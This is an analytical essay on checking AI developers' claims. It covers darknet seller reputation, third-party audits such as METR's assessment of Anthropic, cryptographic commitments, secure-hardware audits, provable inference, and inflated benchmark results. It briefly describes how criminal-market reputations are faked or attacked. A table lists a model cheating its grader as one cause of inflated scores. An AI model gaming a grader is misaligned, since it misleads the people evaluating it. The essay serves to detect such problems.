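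Higher prices for better-rated sellers show that buyers believe the ratings, but buyers could be wrong. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) examines how long sellers lasted on eight drug markets between 2011 and 2023. On seven of them, a rating one star higher was associated with a 33% to 64% lower risk of disappearing at any given time. But the lowest-rated fifth of sellers usually disappeared only slightly sooner than a random sample. Sellers disappear for many reasons besides fraud, so how long they last is only indirect evidence of their honesty.

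### Why one criminal forum's ratings worked

*Then and Now*, by Allodi, Corradin and Massacci, compares two criminal forums. The first, Carders.de, was a mostly German-language market for stolen card numbers. Hackers leaked its entire database in 2010, including members' private messages. The second was a Russian-language market for hacking tools. The researchers joined it under cover and called it HackMarket.ru to conceal its real name.

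On Carders.de, members banned by the administrators had higher reputation scores than ordinary members. The 205 known rippers attracted as many private messages per person as other traders, and in a sample of 50 message threads, 43 were attempts to start a deal. The forum had sensible rules but did not enforce them. New members were supposed to post five messages before they could trade, but more than half of the traders began trading sooner. The elite section required 150 posts and four months' membership, but most of its users had neither when they joined it.

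HackMarket.ru made reputations harder to fake. Applicants had to prove that they owned accounts on other criminal forums. Only members with more than 30 posts could change someone's score, by at most five points a day. Buyers could bring complaints to a public trial, where a seller who failed to reply within seven days lost automatically. One seller accused of keeping $390 never replied, and the forum banned him. Another, in a dispute over $1,400, was cleared after showing that he had never collected the payment. Reputation scores rose with members' rank, and rippers (scammers) and banned members were at the bottom.

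The comparison can't show which rule mattered most, because the forums also differed in language, goods and members, and the researchers had much better data on the one that failed. Still, the background check probably helped the other rules work. Allodi and colleagues point out that accused sellers bothered to defend themselves at trial, which would make little sense if they could easily register again.

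### Signals that anyone can copy

New sellers have no record, so they look for other ways to seem trustworthy. On Hack Forums, a large English-language forum, members make formal contracts and can choose to make the terms public. Marjanov and colleagues analysed 343,921 of these contracts from 2018 to 2022 and found that members completed 49.5% of public contracts and 40.2% of private ones. Newcomers used public contracts most, and usually switched to private ones soon afterwards. In the data up to September 2020, the difference in completion disappeared once the researchers accounted for how many contracts the buyer and seller had already made. Making a contract public may therefore do little by itself to get people to complete it.

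Buyers of stolen card data have even less evidence to judge sellers by. Holt, Smirnova and Hutchings, in *Examining signals of trust in criminal markets online*, studied adverts on six forums from 2007 to 2012 and found that about 78% had received no feedback. Sellers who had posted more on the forum or who advertised customer support received more praise. But Lee (2021), in *Understanding Signals Within the Online Stolen Data Market*, compared the prices of 1,055 products from 40 sellers and found that sellers with a customer service line charged about 90% less, which Lee took as a sign of unreliability. Offering escrow made no significant difference in either study.

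One study measured praise and the other measured price, but neither checked what sellers delivered. But a ripper can easily add "24-hour support" to an advert, so the phrase is probably not a reliable sign of honesty. A long posting history is better evidence, because it takes time to build and a seller could lose it.

### How sellers fake a good record

Even genuine ratings can be hard to interpret when almost all of them are good. On the original Silk Road, 97.8% of 184,804 reviews gave four or five stars and only 1.4% gave one or two, according to Nautilus' *How Darknet Sellers Build Trust*. The reviews could still be genuine. If bad sellers leave, most of those who remain will deserve their stars. Some cheated buyers may also keep quiet because the seller knows their address.

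When nearly every seller has a high average rating, the share of bad reviews is easier to interpret than the average. Sellers with averages of 4.96 and 4.80 look almost equally good, but if every review gives either five stars or one, 1% of the first seller's reviews are bad and 5% of the second's are.

Sellers can also buy praise or write it themselves. Marjanov and colleagues read 2,500 of the public contracts on Hack Forums and found that about 10% were for trading reputation on the forum. Some members received free goods in exchange for a review. An AI developer does something similar when it gives selected reviewers early access to a model, since a reviewer who is harsh may not be invited again. Allowing only customers to post reviews is a limited safeguard, because a seller can pose as its own customer. If the market takes a 5% commission, 100 fake purchases of a $10 item cost the seller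 only $50.

Complaints don't always reveal which sellers have faked their reputations. Holt and colleagues found that sellers with more negative comments also had more positive ones. Successful sellers may attract more of both, but rippers may also be using false praise to hide complaints about them.

A seller with a bad reputation can start again under a new name. Carders.de had banned 148 duplicate accounts, and all of those that posted in the elite section did so before reaching the required 150 posts. Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, but this also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Impostors can also use an established name, as the many copycats of WormGPT did.

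The most expensive trick is to behave well on small sales and then cheat on a large one. A seller that cheats only when it can gain more than 90 will honestly complete any number of deals on which it could steal 10, then keep the money from a deal worth 200. Its perfect record was accurate but gave little evidence of how it would act on the large deal. AD0, the trusted guarantor who kept REvil's money, is a similar case. Before relying on a record, a buyer should check whether the seller has ever had as much to gain by cheating as it does now.

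Competitors can use fake reviews to ruin a good reputation. Cuevas and Christin estimated the cost of doing this to one of the largest sellers on a market called Nemesis, who had 742 reviews averaging 4.99 stars and whose cheapest item cost $9. Lowering the average by one star would take about 250 one-star reviews and cost a little over $2,200. At that ratio of about one fake review for every three real ones, doing the same to a newcomer with 20 perfect reviews would take only seven, or $63 at the same price. Nobody tested such an attack. On another market, critical comments on Reddit had no significant effect on how long sellers lasted, perhaps because other users often disputed them.

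The police could also use slander. *Cooperation and distrust in extra-legal networks* (Sebagh, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2022) considers attacks on reputation as an alternative to arresting criminals or shutting down their markets. A sudden run of bad reviews from new accounts therefore deserves as much suspicion as a sudden run of good ones.

### Do AI developers have enough to lose?

Reputation should work better for AI developers than for drug sellers. The leading models come from a few well-known companies that hope to stay in business for decades. A company such as Google can't reopen under another name, as the anonymous operator of a shadow API can. Customers also find out quickly whether a coding model is good. For claims that customers can check in everyday use, a developer's reputation is fairly good evidence.

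Reputation is much weaker evidence for claims about rare disasters, because events seldom test them. If a false claim has only a 2% chance of being exposed, the limit of 90 falls to 1.8.

The customers who find out about an exaggeration may not be the ones who care. A company that likes its coding tool probably won't cancel its subscription because the developer misreported a biology test. Customers also gain nothing by leaving if the other developers exaggerate just as much.

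Competition can also shorten a developer's horizon. Suppose it believes there is a 50% chance each year that a rival will make its product worthless. Then *d* can't be higher than 0.5, and the limit is at most 10. The gain from exaggerating may also grow, if a bold claim brings in the money to train the next model. Individual executives may have even shorter horizons, because they can sell their shares or move to another company before anyone discovers the exaggeration.

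### Keeping a scored record

A developer's general reputation mixes product quality, advertising and gossip. A checker can get better evidence by recording what the developer claimed and comparing it with what happened:

1. Save each claim word for word on the day it appears, with the version of the model. Companies edit their web pages.
2. Write down what would make the claim false, and by what date.
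3. Include every claim of the chosen kind, so that memorable failures don't crowd out the claims that proved true.
4. When the date comes, mark the claim as true, false, late or impossible to verify, and save the evidence.
5. For claims about scores, record the size and direction of the error.

The direction of each error matters because opposite errors can cancel out when averaged. A developer that overstates its model's coding score by 10 points and understates its hacking score by 10 has an average error of zero.

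Promises are often easier to score than claims about a model because many have a deadline. The table shows the method applied to three promises.

| Promise | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2025: a revised safety policy within three months | xAI published it in August | Late |
| Google, 2023: reports on significant new public models | Gemini 2.5 Pro became available in March 2025, and its first report followed about three weeks later | Disputed, because Google called the March release experimental |
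| OpenAI, July 2023: a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years | OpenAI broke up the team responsible in May 2024 | Not due until July 2027, and hard for outsiders to measure |

Only xAI's promise was clear enough to check by date alone. Google's left room to argue about what counts as a release. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the OpenAI team never received the promised computing power, but the company's own records would be much better evidence.

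A few groups already keep records like this. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to developers' safety policies and noticed xAI's missed deadline. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on preventing theft of the files that contain their models. But the researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a zero may mean that a company keeps its security arrangements secret. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is less useful here because it mainly grades companies' current safety practices rather than whether their past statements were true.

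Short records leave a lot of uncertainty. If a developer's claims have held up nine times out of ten, its long-run rate could still be as low as about 56%. Even so, a record gives a checker a better starting point than a guess. If 80% of a developer's similar claims have proved true, and its new claim passes the test described earlier, which multiplies the odds by 4.5, the chance that the new claim is true rises from 80% to about 95%. "Similar" should mean that the developer had as much to gain from exaggerating and that outsiders were as likely to catch it.

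Developers that know about the record may try to improve it by making many easy promises, much as drug sellers can build up ratings on small sales. Scoring high-stakes claims separately makes this less effective. Developers could also make their claims too vague to score, so the record should show how many were impossible to verify. A developer that reports its own mistake should get a better mark than one that waits for somebody else to find it. Otherwise the record would give developers another reason to hide their mistakes.

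## Checking evidence that the seller keeps secret

The best evidence for a developer's claim is often in files that outsiders can't read. One solution is for an inspector to read the files in confidence and publish a verdict. Another is to use cryptography, which can prove some facts about a file without revealing its contents.

### The problem of selling a secret

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why information is hard to sell. Buyers don't know what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Used cars don't have this problem, because buyers have to return the car after a test drive.

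*The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes a trade where the paradox is severe. Governments and security companies buy knowledge of software flaws that the software's maker hasn't discovered, often along with an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. A demonstration doesn't solve the problem, because the seller could rig one on their own computer, and one on the buyer's computer would let the buyer record the attack and copy it.

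Even a description can reveal too much. In one of Miller's examples, a seller mentions that a flaw affects every version of a program after 3.21a. The buyer can then compare 3.21a with the next version and find the flaw among the changes without paying.

Miller's first sale shows that the seller carries the risk. In August 2006 a government organisation agreed to pay $80,000 for an exploit if it worked on a particular version of Linux. Miller had to hand it over for testing. Two weeks later the organisation was still deciding, and it could have refused to pay and kept the exploit. Miller settled for $50,000 whether or not the exploit worked, and received a cheque in September. Miller was also helping an acquaintance sell a flaw in PowerPoint and had agreed a price of $12,000, but then Microsoft fixed the flaw, which made it worthless.

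Miller suggested that the buyer and seller could meet in person. The buyer would install a clean copy of the software on the seller's computer, and the seller would attack it over a cable and then take the computer home. This would show that the exploit worked without revealing how, but the seller could have tampered with the hardware, and the process would be slow and expensive.

A trusted broker could test the exploit and hold the payment, like the guarantor on a criminal forum. Miller argued for such a service because no general one existed in 2007. The companies that bought or brokered flaws wanted to see the exploit before making an offer, so sellers still had to trust them. But a broker would at least risk its reputation by cheating a seller.

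AI developers have a similar problem. A developer could support a claim that its research has sped up by publishing how quickly its training methods are improving, but that would show rivals which methods work. Even a hint might be enough to help them, as with version 3.21a. Members of the public who want to check the claim aren't offering to buy the secret either, so the developer would give up the secret's value for nothing.

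### What an inspector can vouch for

An audit is more reliable when the auditor can see the important evidence instead of taking the developer's word for it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how strong a conclusion an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about one system | The best current practice, and their recommended minimum for advanced AI |
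| AAL-2 | More confidential material, fewer of the company's own statements, and a look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Today's audits can find honest mistakes, weak reasoning and some exaggeration, but they can't rule out that a developer has deceived the auditor. For example, a developer could leave a damaging file out of the folder it hands over.

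Brundage and colleagues also want audits to expire. A finding about one version of a model may become misleading within weeks, once the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want each audit to list the conditions under which it holds, and to be withdrawn automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an attempt to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because if AI helps to build better AI, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

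METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

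Anthropic also shared scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. This matters because a company's unreleased models may already be speeding up its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. It could therefore check whether Anthropic's records supported a conclusion, but it relied on Anthropic to provide them.

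METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed. The evidence included Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
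| The index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the true uncertainty is greater. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

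METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave these estimates little weight. An employee who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the model to train.

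### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information before METR published. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether its findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, but some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

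METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning and, as Brinsa reports, wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

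Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a rival would like to know which methods had sped up training. But the right to redact would also let a developer remove evidence that was merely embarrassing. An inspector who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions can help by judging whether the redactions are justified. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) did this and found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

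METR kept control of its conclusions, so the redactions didn't change its headline estimate, but they did prevent readers from checking how METR reached it. Readers who don't trust METR have to rely mainly on the benchmark index, which could support anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought METR was implying that its full case was stronger than the published one. He accepted the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but wanted Congress to see the complete version and suggested a subpoena.

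It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred, because rapid acceleration may worry regulators but also impresses investors. METR contradicted its host on at least one point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold when the company reported in August.

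A developer can also influence an assessment by limiting what the inspector checks. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic cancelled this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check might have been impractical, or Anthropic might have disliked the likely result. METR disclosed the cancellation, but a developer that can cancel checks in secret can keep only the ones it expects to pass.

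The terms have been improving for readers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw at any point, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require some redactions.

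### Who the inspector depends on

Before METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges wrote that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors.

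One member of METR's team for the Anthropic assessment had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this conflict of interest and had a colleague without one review that person's work. METR also pointed out that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions.

An experiment in India shows how badly an inspector's incentives can distort a report. In the state of Gujarat, many factories had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did.

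The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 factories for two years. About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for being accurate.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest people. Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters reduced it most. The new system combined several changes, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

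METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which avoids the most obvious problem in Gujarat, but it still depends on Anthropic for access. Suppose an inspector worried about losing access passes a quarter of the exaggerated claims it should fail. In the earlier example, 20% of exaggerating developers passed an honest test, and a pass raised the probability that a claim was true from 46% to 79%. With the lenient inspector, 40% of them pass, and a pass raises the probability only to 66%.

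Assigning evaluators at random would weaken the developer's hold over them, but few organisations have the necessary expertise. It would be easier to have a second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, re-examine a random fifth of the first one's findings. If the first evaluator had distorted five findings, there would be about a 67% chance that the second would re-examine at least one of them.

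Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also suggest that companies could publish a redacted report and give the full one to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Under that arrangement, Anthropic could have kept its methods from competitors while a government official checked METR's reasoning.

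Somebody also has to act on honest reports. In Gujarat, a regulator could punish factories for serious violations. METR can publish a worrying conclusion about Anthropic, but it can't make the company act on it.

### Employees who talk to inspectors

Inspectors rely on employees to explain the records and to mention any that the seller didn't hand over. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely employees can do this. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

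The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI's policies allowed. Employees who share confidential material carelessly can do serious damage, and a company has to be able to stop them. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now say less to evaluators because they aren't sure what they're allowed to share. Developers could reduce that uncertainty by making a written agreement with the evaluator beforehand about what staff may discuss and whom to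 ask about doubtful cases.

### Fixing the evidence in advance

Cryptography can reduce how much readers have to trust an inspector. The simplest tool is a commitment, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file to fix its contents without revealing them. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string, and with a modern method nobody can practically find a second file that produces the same string.

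Miller used a commitment during the sale of the Linux exploit. After waiting two weeks, Miller posted the exploit's fingerprint on a public mailing list, in a message disguised as a search for another researcher. If the buyer had claimed the discovery, Miller could have produced the exploit and shown that it matched the fingerprint, but the fingerprint gave Miller no way to make the buyer pay.

An AI developer could commit to its danger threshold before a test, and the evaluator could commit to the questions, so that neither could change them without the other noticing. Commitments could also help with redactions. A developer and an inspector could publish the fingerprint of their full report, then release the report itself two years later, when its methods were worth little to rivals. Readers could then confirm that nobody had changed the report since the fingerprint was published.

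A short secret needs extra protection. If a developer commits to a whole-number score from 0 to 100, anyone can compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file and revealing the string along with the score.

A developer could also cheat by committing to all 101 possible scores and later revealing only the correct one. Readers should therefore ask for a complete list of the commitments and a date for opening all of them. A commitment shows only that a file hasn't changed, not that it was accurate.

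### Testing inside secure hardware

Suppose an evaluator doesn't want the developer to see its test questions, and the developer doesn't want the evaluator to copy its model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose a solution in *Attestable Audits*. They run the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. In outline, it works like this:

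1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test, and each can inspect it.
2. The computer loads the program into the sealed area. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Both sides check the signature. The developer then sends its encrypted model and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases the score, with a signed record of which model, questions and program produced it.

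This resembles the meeting Miller suggested, except that the chip replaces the two suspicious people watching each other. The researchers built a prototype and ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. Customers can also use the signed record to check later that they are using the model that passed.

The weak point is the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such a key can forge the signature in step 2. The attack needs physical access to the computer, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre. Running the test on a neutral company's machines would be safer, but both sides would then have to trust that company and the chip's manufacturer.

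### Proving which model answered

Anthropic and researchers at several other institutions have built a system that doesn't depend on secure chips. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. The statistical tests that buyers use on shadow APIs can only make this more or less likely. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives figures for a trial on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick:

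1. The provider commits to the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. The customer downloads the commitment, which is 6.5 megabytes.
3. The customer sends a prompt. The provider returns the answer with a proof that the committed model produced it, which takes up 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens.
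4. The customer's computer checks the proof in about 17 to 21 seconds.

The proof is a zkSNARK, a compact proof that a calculation followed the rules. An honest provider must always be able to produce a valid proof, and a dishonest one must have practically no chance of passing off a false one. The proof must also reveal nothing about the weights, so that developers of closed models can use the method.

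The main obstacle is the cost of producing the proof. Producing an answer with its proof took about 72 times as much work per processor as producing the answer alone, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load in the trial. At those rates, an answer that normally costs one cent to compute would cost about 70 to 95 cents, which few customers would pay for every request.

Providers may not have to prove every answer. If a customer could wait until the answers arrived before choosing which ones the provider must prove, the provider wouldn't know which ones it could safely fake. As with the perfect probes described earlier, 14 random checks would usually catch a provider that swapped a fifth of its requests. Proving one answer in a thousand would add less than 10% to the provider's computing bill, even at the highest cost in the trial.

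The time required is also manageable for a capability test. FlashProve can process about 110 tokens a second on one high-end processor. For a test with 200 questions of 1,024 tokens each, producing the proofs would take about half an hour, and checking them would take the evaluator just under an hour. Models that reason at length can use many times more tokens per question, so their tests would take correspondingly longer.

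Such proofs could show that the model on sale is the one an evaluator tested. A developer might send evaluators a carefully prepared version of a model and sell customers another. If the evaluator publishes the commitment for the version it tested, customers can demand proofs against the same commitment. Somebody still has to confirm which model the commitment belongs to, because a provider could commit to a cheap model and sell it under an expensive one's name. Outsiders can confirm this themselves if the model's weights are public, but otherwise they need an evaluator who has seen the weights.

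FlashProve is still a prototype. Its developers used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to show that the method is sound. But Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version and the working code may not match exactly, and someone has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally checked in the same way. A mistake there probably wouldn't let a false proof pass, because the customer's program would reject it, but it could leak information about the model.

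A valid proof shows that the promised model produced the answer, not that the answer is right. If the answer cites a court case that doesn't exist, the proof will still pass. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can do legal research has to check the cited cases.

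## Finding overstated capability results

A score can overstate what a model can do, even when the promised model wrote every answer. This has five common causes, each with its own check.

| Why the score is too high | Check |
|---|---|
| The model saw the test questions during training | Ask new questions of the same difficulty |
| The developer submitted a special version | Retest the version on sale |
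| The developer reported the best of many attempts | Ask for every attempt |
| The model had a bigger computing budget than its rivals | Give every model the same budget |
| The model cheated the grader | Read the transcripts |

### Questions the model has seen before

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes the questions and answers of many benchmarks. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model has seen 40 of the 200 questions in a test, and it gets all 40 right but only 60% of the others. Its score is 68%, although 60% would be a better guide to how it handles new work.

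For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems to match a well-known arithmetic benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models' scores hardly changed. A public test doesn't inflate every model's score equally, so evaluators need to measure contamination for each model.

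New questions have to be as hard as the old ones, and there have to be enough of them. With 200 questions in each set, a drop of less than about 9 percentage points could be due to chance. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, had trouble matching difficulty when it tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that players have discussed online for years. To check whether the models were relying on what they had read, it also tested them on the 2026 sequel. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But the sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players also do better on it. The result suggests that the model can play without having memorised the game, but it doesn't show how much the model's reading helped with the original.

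Testers can prevent leaks by keeping their questions private, but readers then have to trust whoever holds the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines this risk.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Visitors make up their own questions, so a developer can't simply train a model on the answers.

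In April 2025 Meta announced an open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, with an LMArena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The announcement mentioned that an "experimental chat version" had earned the score, which was not the version people could download. When LMArena tested the downloadable version a few days later, it came 32nd.

Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of customised versions, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to voters. It changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

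Meta disclosed which version it had tested, so its statement was accurate if read closely, but it still overstated what customers would get. The retest was cheap and took only days because the real model was public, and nobody had to establish what Meta had intended.

### The best of ten

A developer can inflate a score without customising anything, by measuring many times and reporting the highest result. Suppose ten versions of a model would all score 50 on a perfectly accurate test, but the real test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Any one version has a 16% chance of scoring above 52, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%.

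The highest score among *n* versions averages 50 + 2*e*ₙ, where *e*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten versions, *e*ₙ is about 1.54, so the best one scores 53.1 on average.

| Versions tested | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 51.1 |
| 5 | 52.3 |
| 10 | 53.1 |
| 27 | 54.0 |
| 100 | 55.0 |

If the developer tests the winner again, it will score 50 on average, because its lead was luck. In practice, some versions really are better. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten will score about 54.4 and then about 52.2 on a retest, so half of the apparent gain was real. Either way, a reader can't correct for luck from the winning score alone, but can do so roughly if they also know how many versions the developer tried and how much their scores varied.

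Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that LMArena let developers test unreleased models under code names and publish only the score they liked. The researchers counted 27 such models from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before Llama 4 came out, and ten from Google. They couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much either company gained.

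They also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. The formula above implies that the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

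The paper's simulations are harder to rely on, because it puts the gain from testing 10 versions at about 100 points in one place and the gain from testing 20 at about 50 in another. Several of its authors worked for Cohere, a developer whose models competed on LMArena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few contests.

LMArena replied that it had publicly described its testing of unreleased models since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many as it wanted. It also said that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because nobody else could test them. That is a reasonable objection to ranking them beside released models, but LMArena could still publish how many versions each developer had tried. Singh and colleagues proposed limiting how many unreleased models a developer can test, such as three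 at a time, and banning the withdrawal of scores. LMArena can also remove the part of the gain that comes from luck by ignoring votes cast before a model's release.

Private testing also gives developers thousands of real visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. As the share from LMArena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. New questions from LMArena's visitors wouldn't reveal how narrow this improvement is, because the model has learned what those visitors like. A checker would need questions from a different group of people, ideally the model's prospective buyers.

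Newer models have long since overtaken the ones in this dispute. LMArena, once a university project, is now a company that investors valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026, and it sells testing services to some of the developers it ranks. That gives it more to lose from a scandal, but also more reason to keep developers happy.

### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath questions

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved just over 25% of them, while no other model had solved even 2%. OpenAI said it had used "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it let the model do a lot of computing for each problem.

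OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it two days later. The gap between that and OpenAI's own score is too large to be due to chance. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better tools or more computing power, and noted that the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's. OpenAI staff said they had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. The organisation behind another benchmark, ARC-AGI, confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December.

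The December chart had also included a lower score, close to what Epoch AI later found, but the headlines were about the 25%. So the o3 result combined an unequal budget with a special version of the model, and the high score may well have been accurate for that version, which no customer could buy. A fair comparison would have given every model the same computing budget, or shown each model's score at several budgets. For customers, a budget in dollars is usually more useful than one in tokens, because a token from one model can cost many times as much as a token from another.

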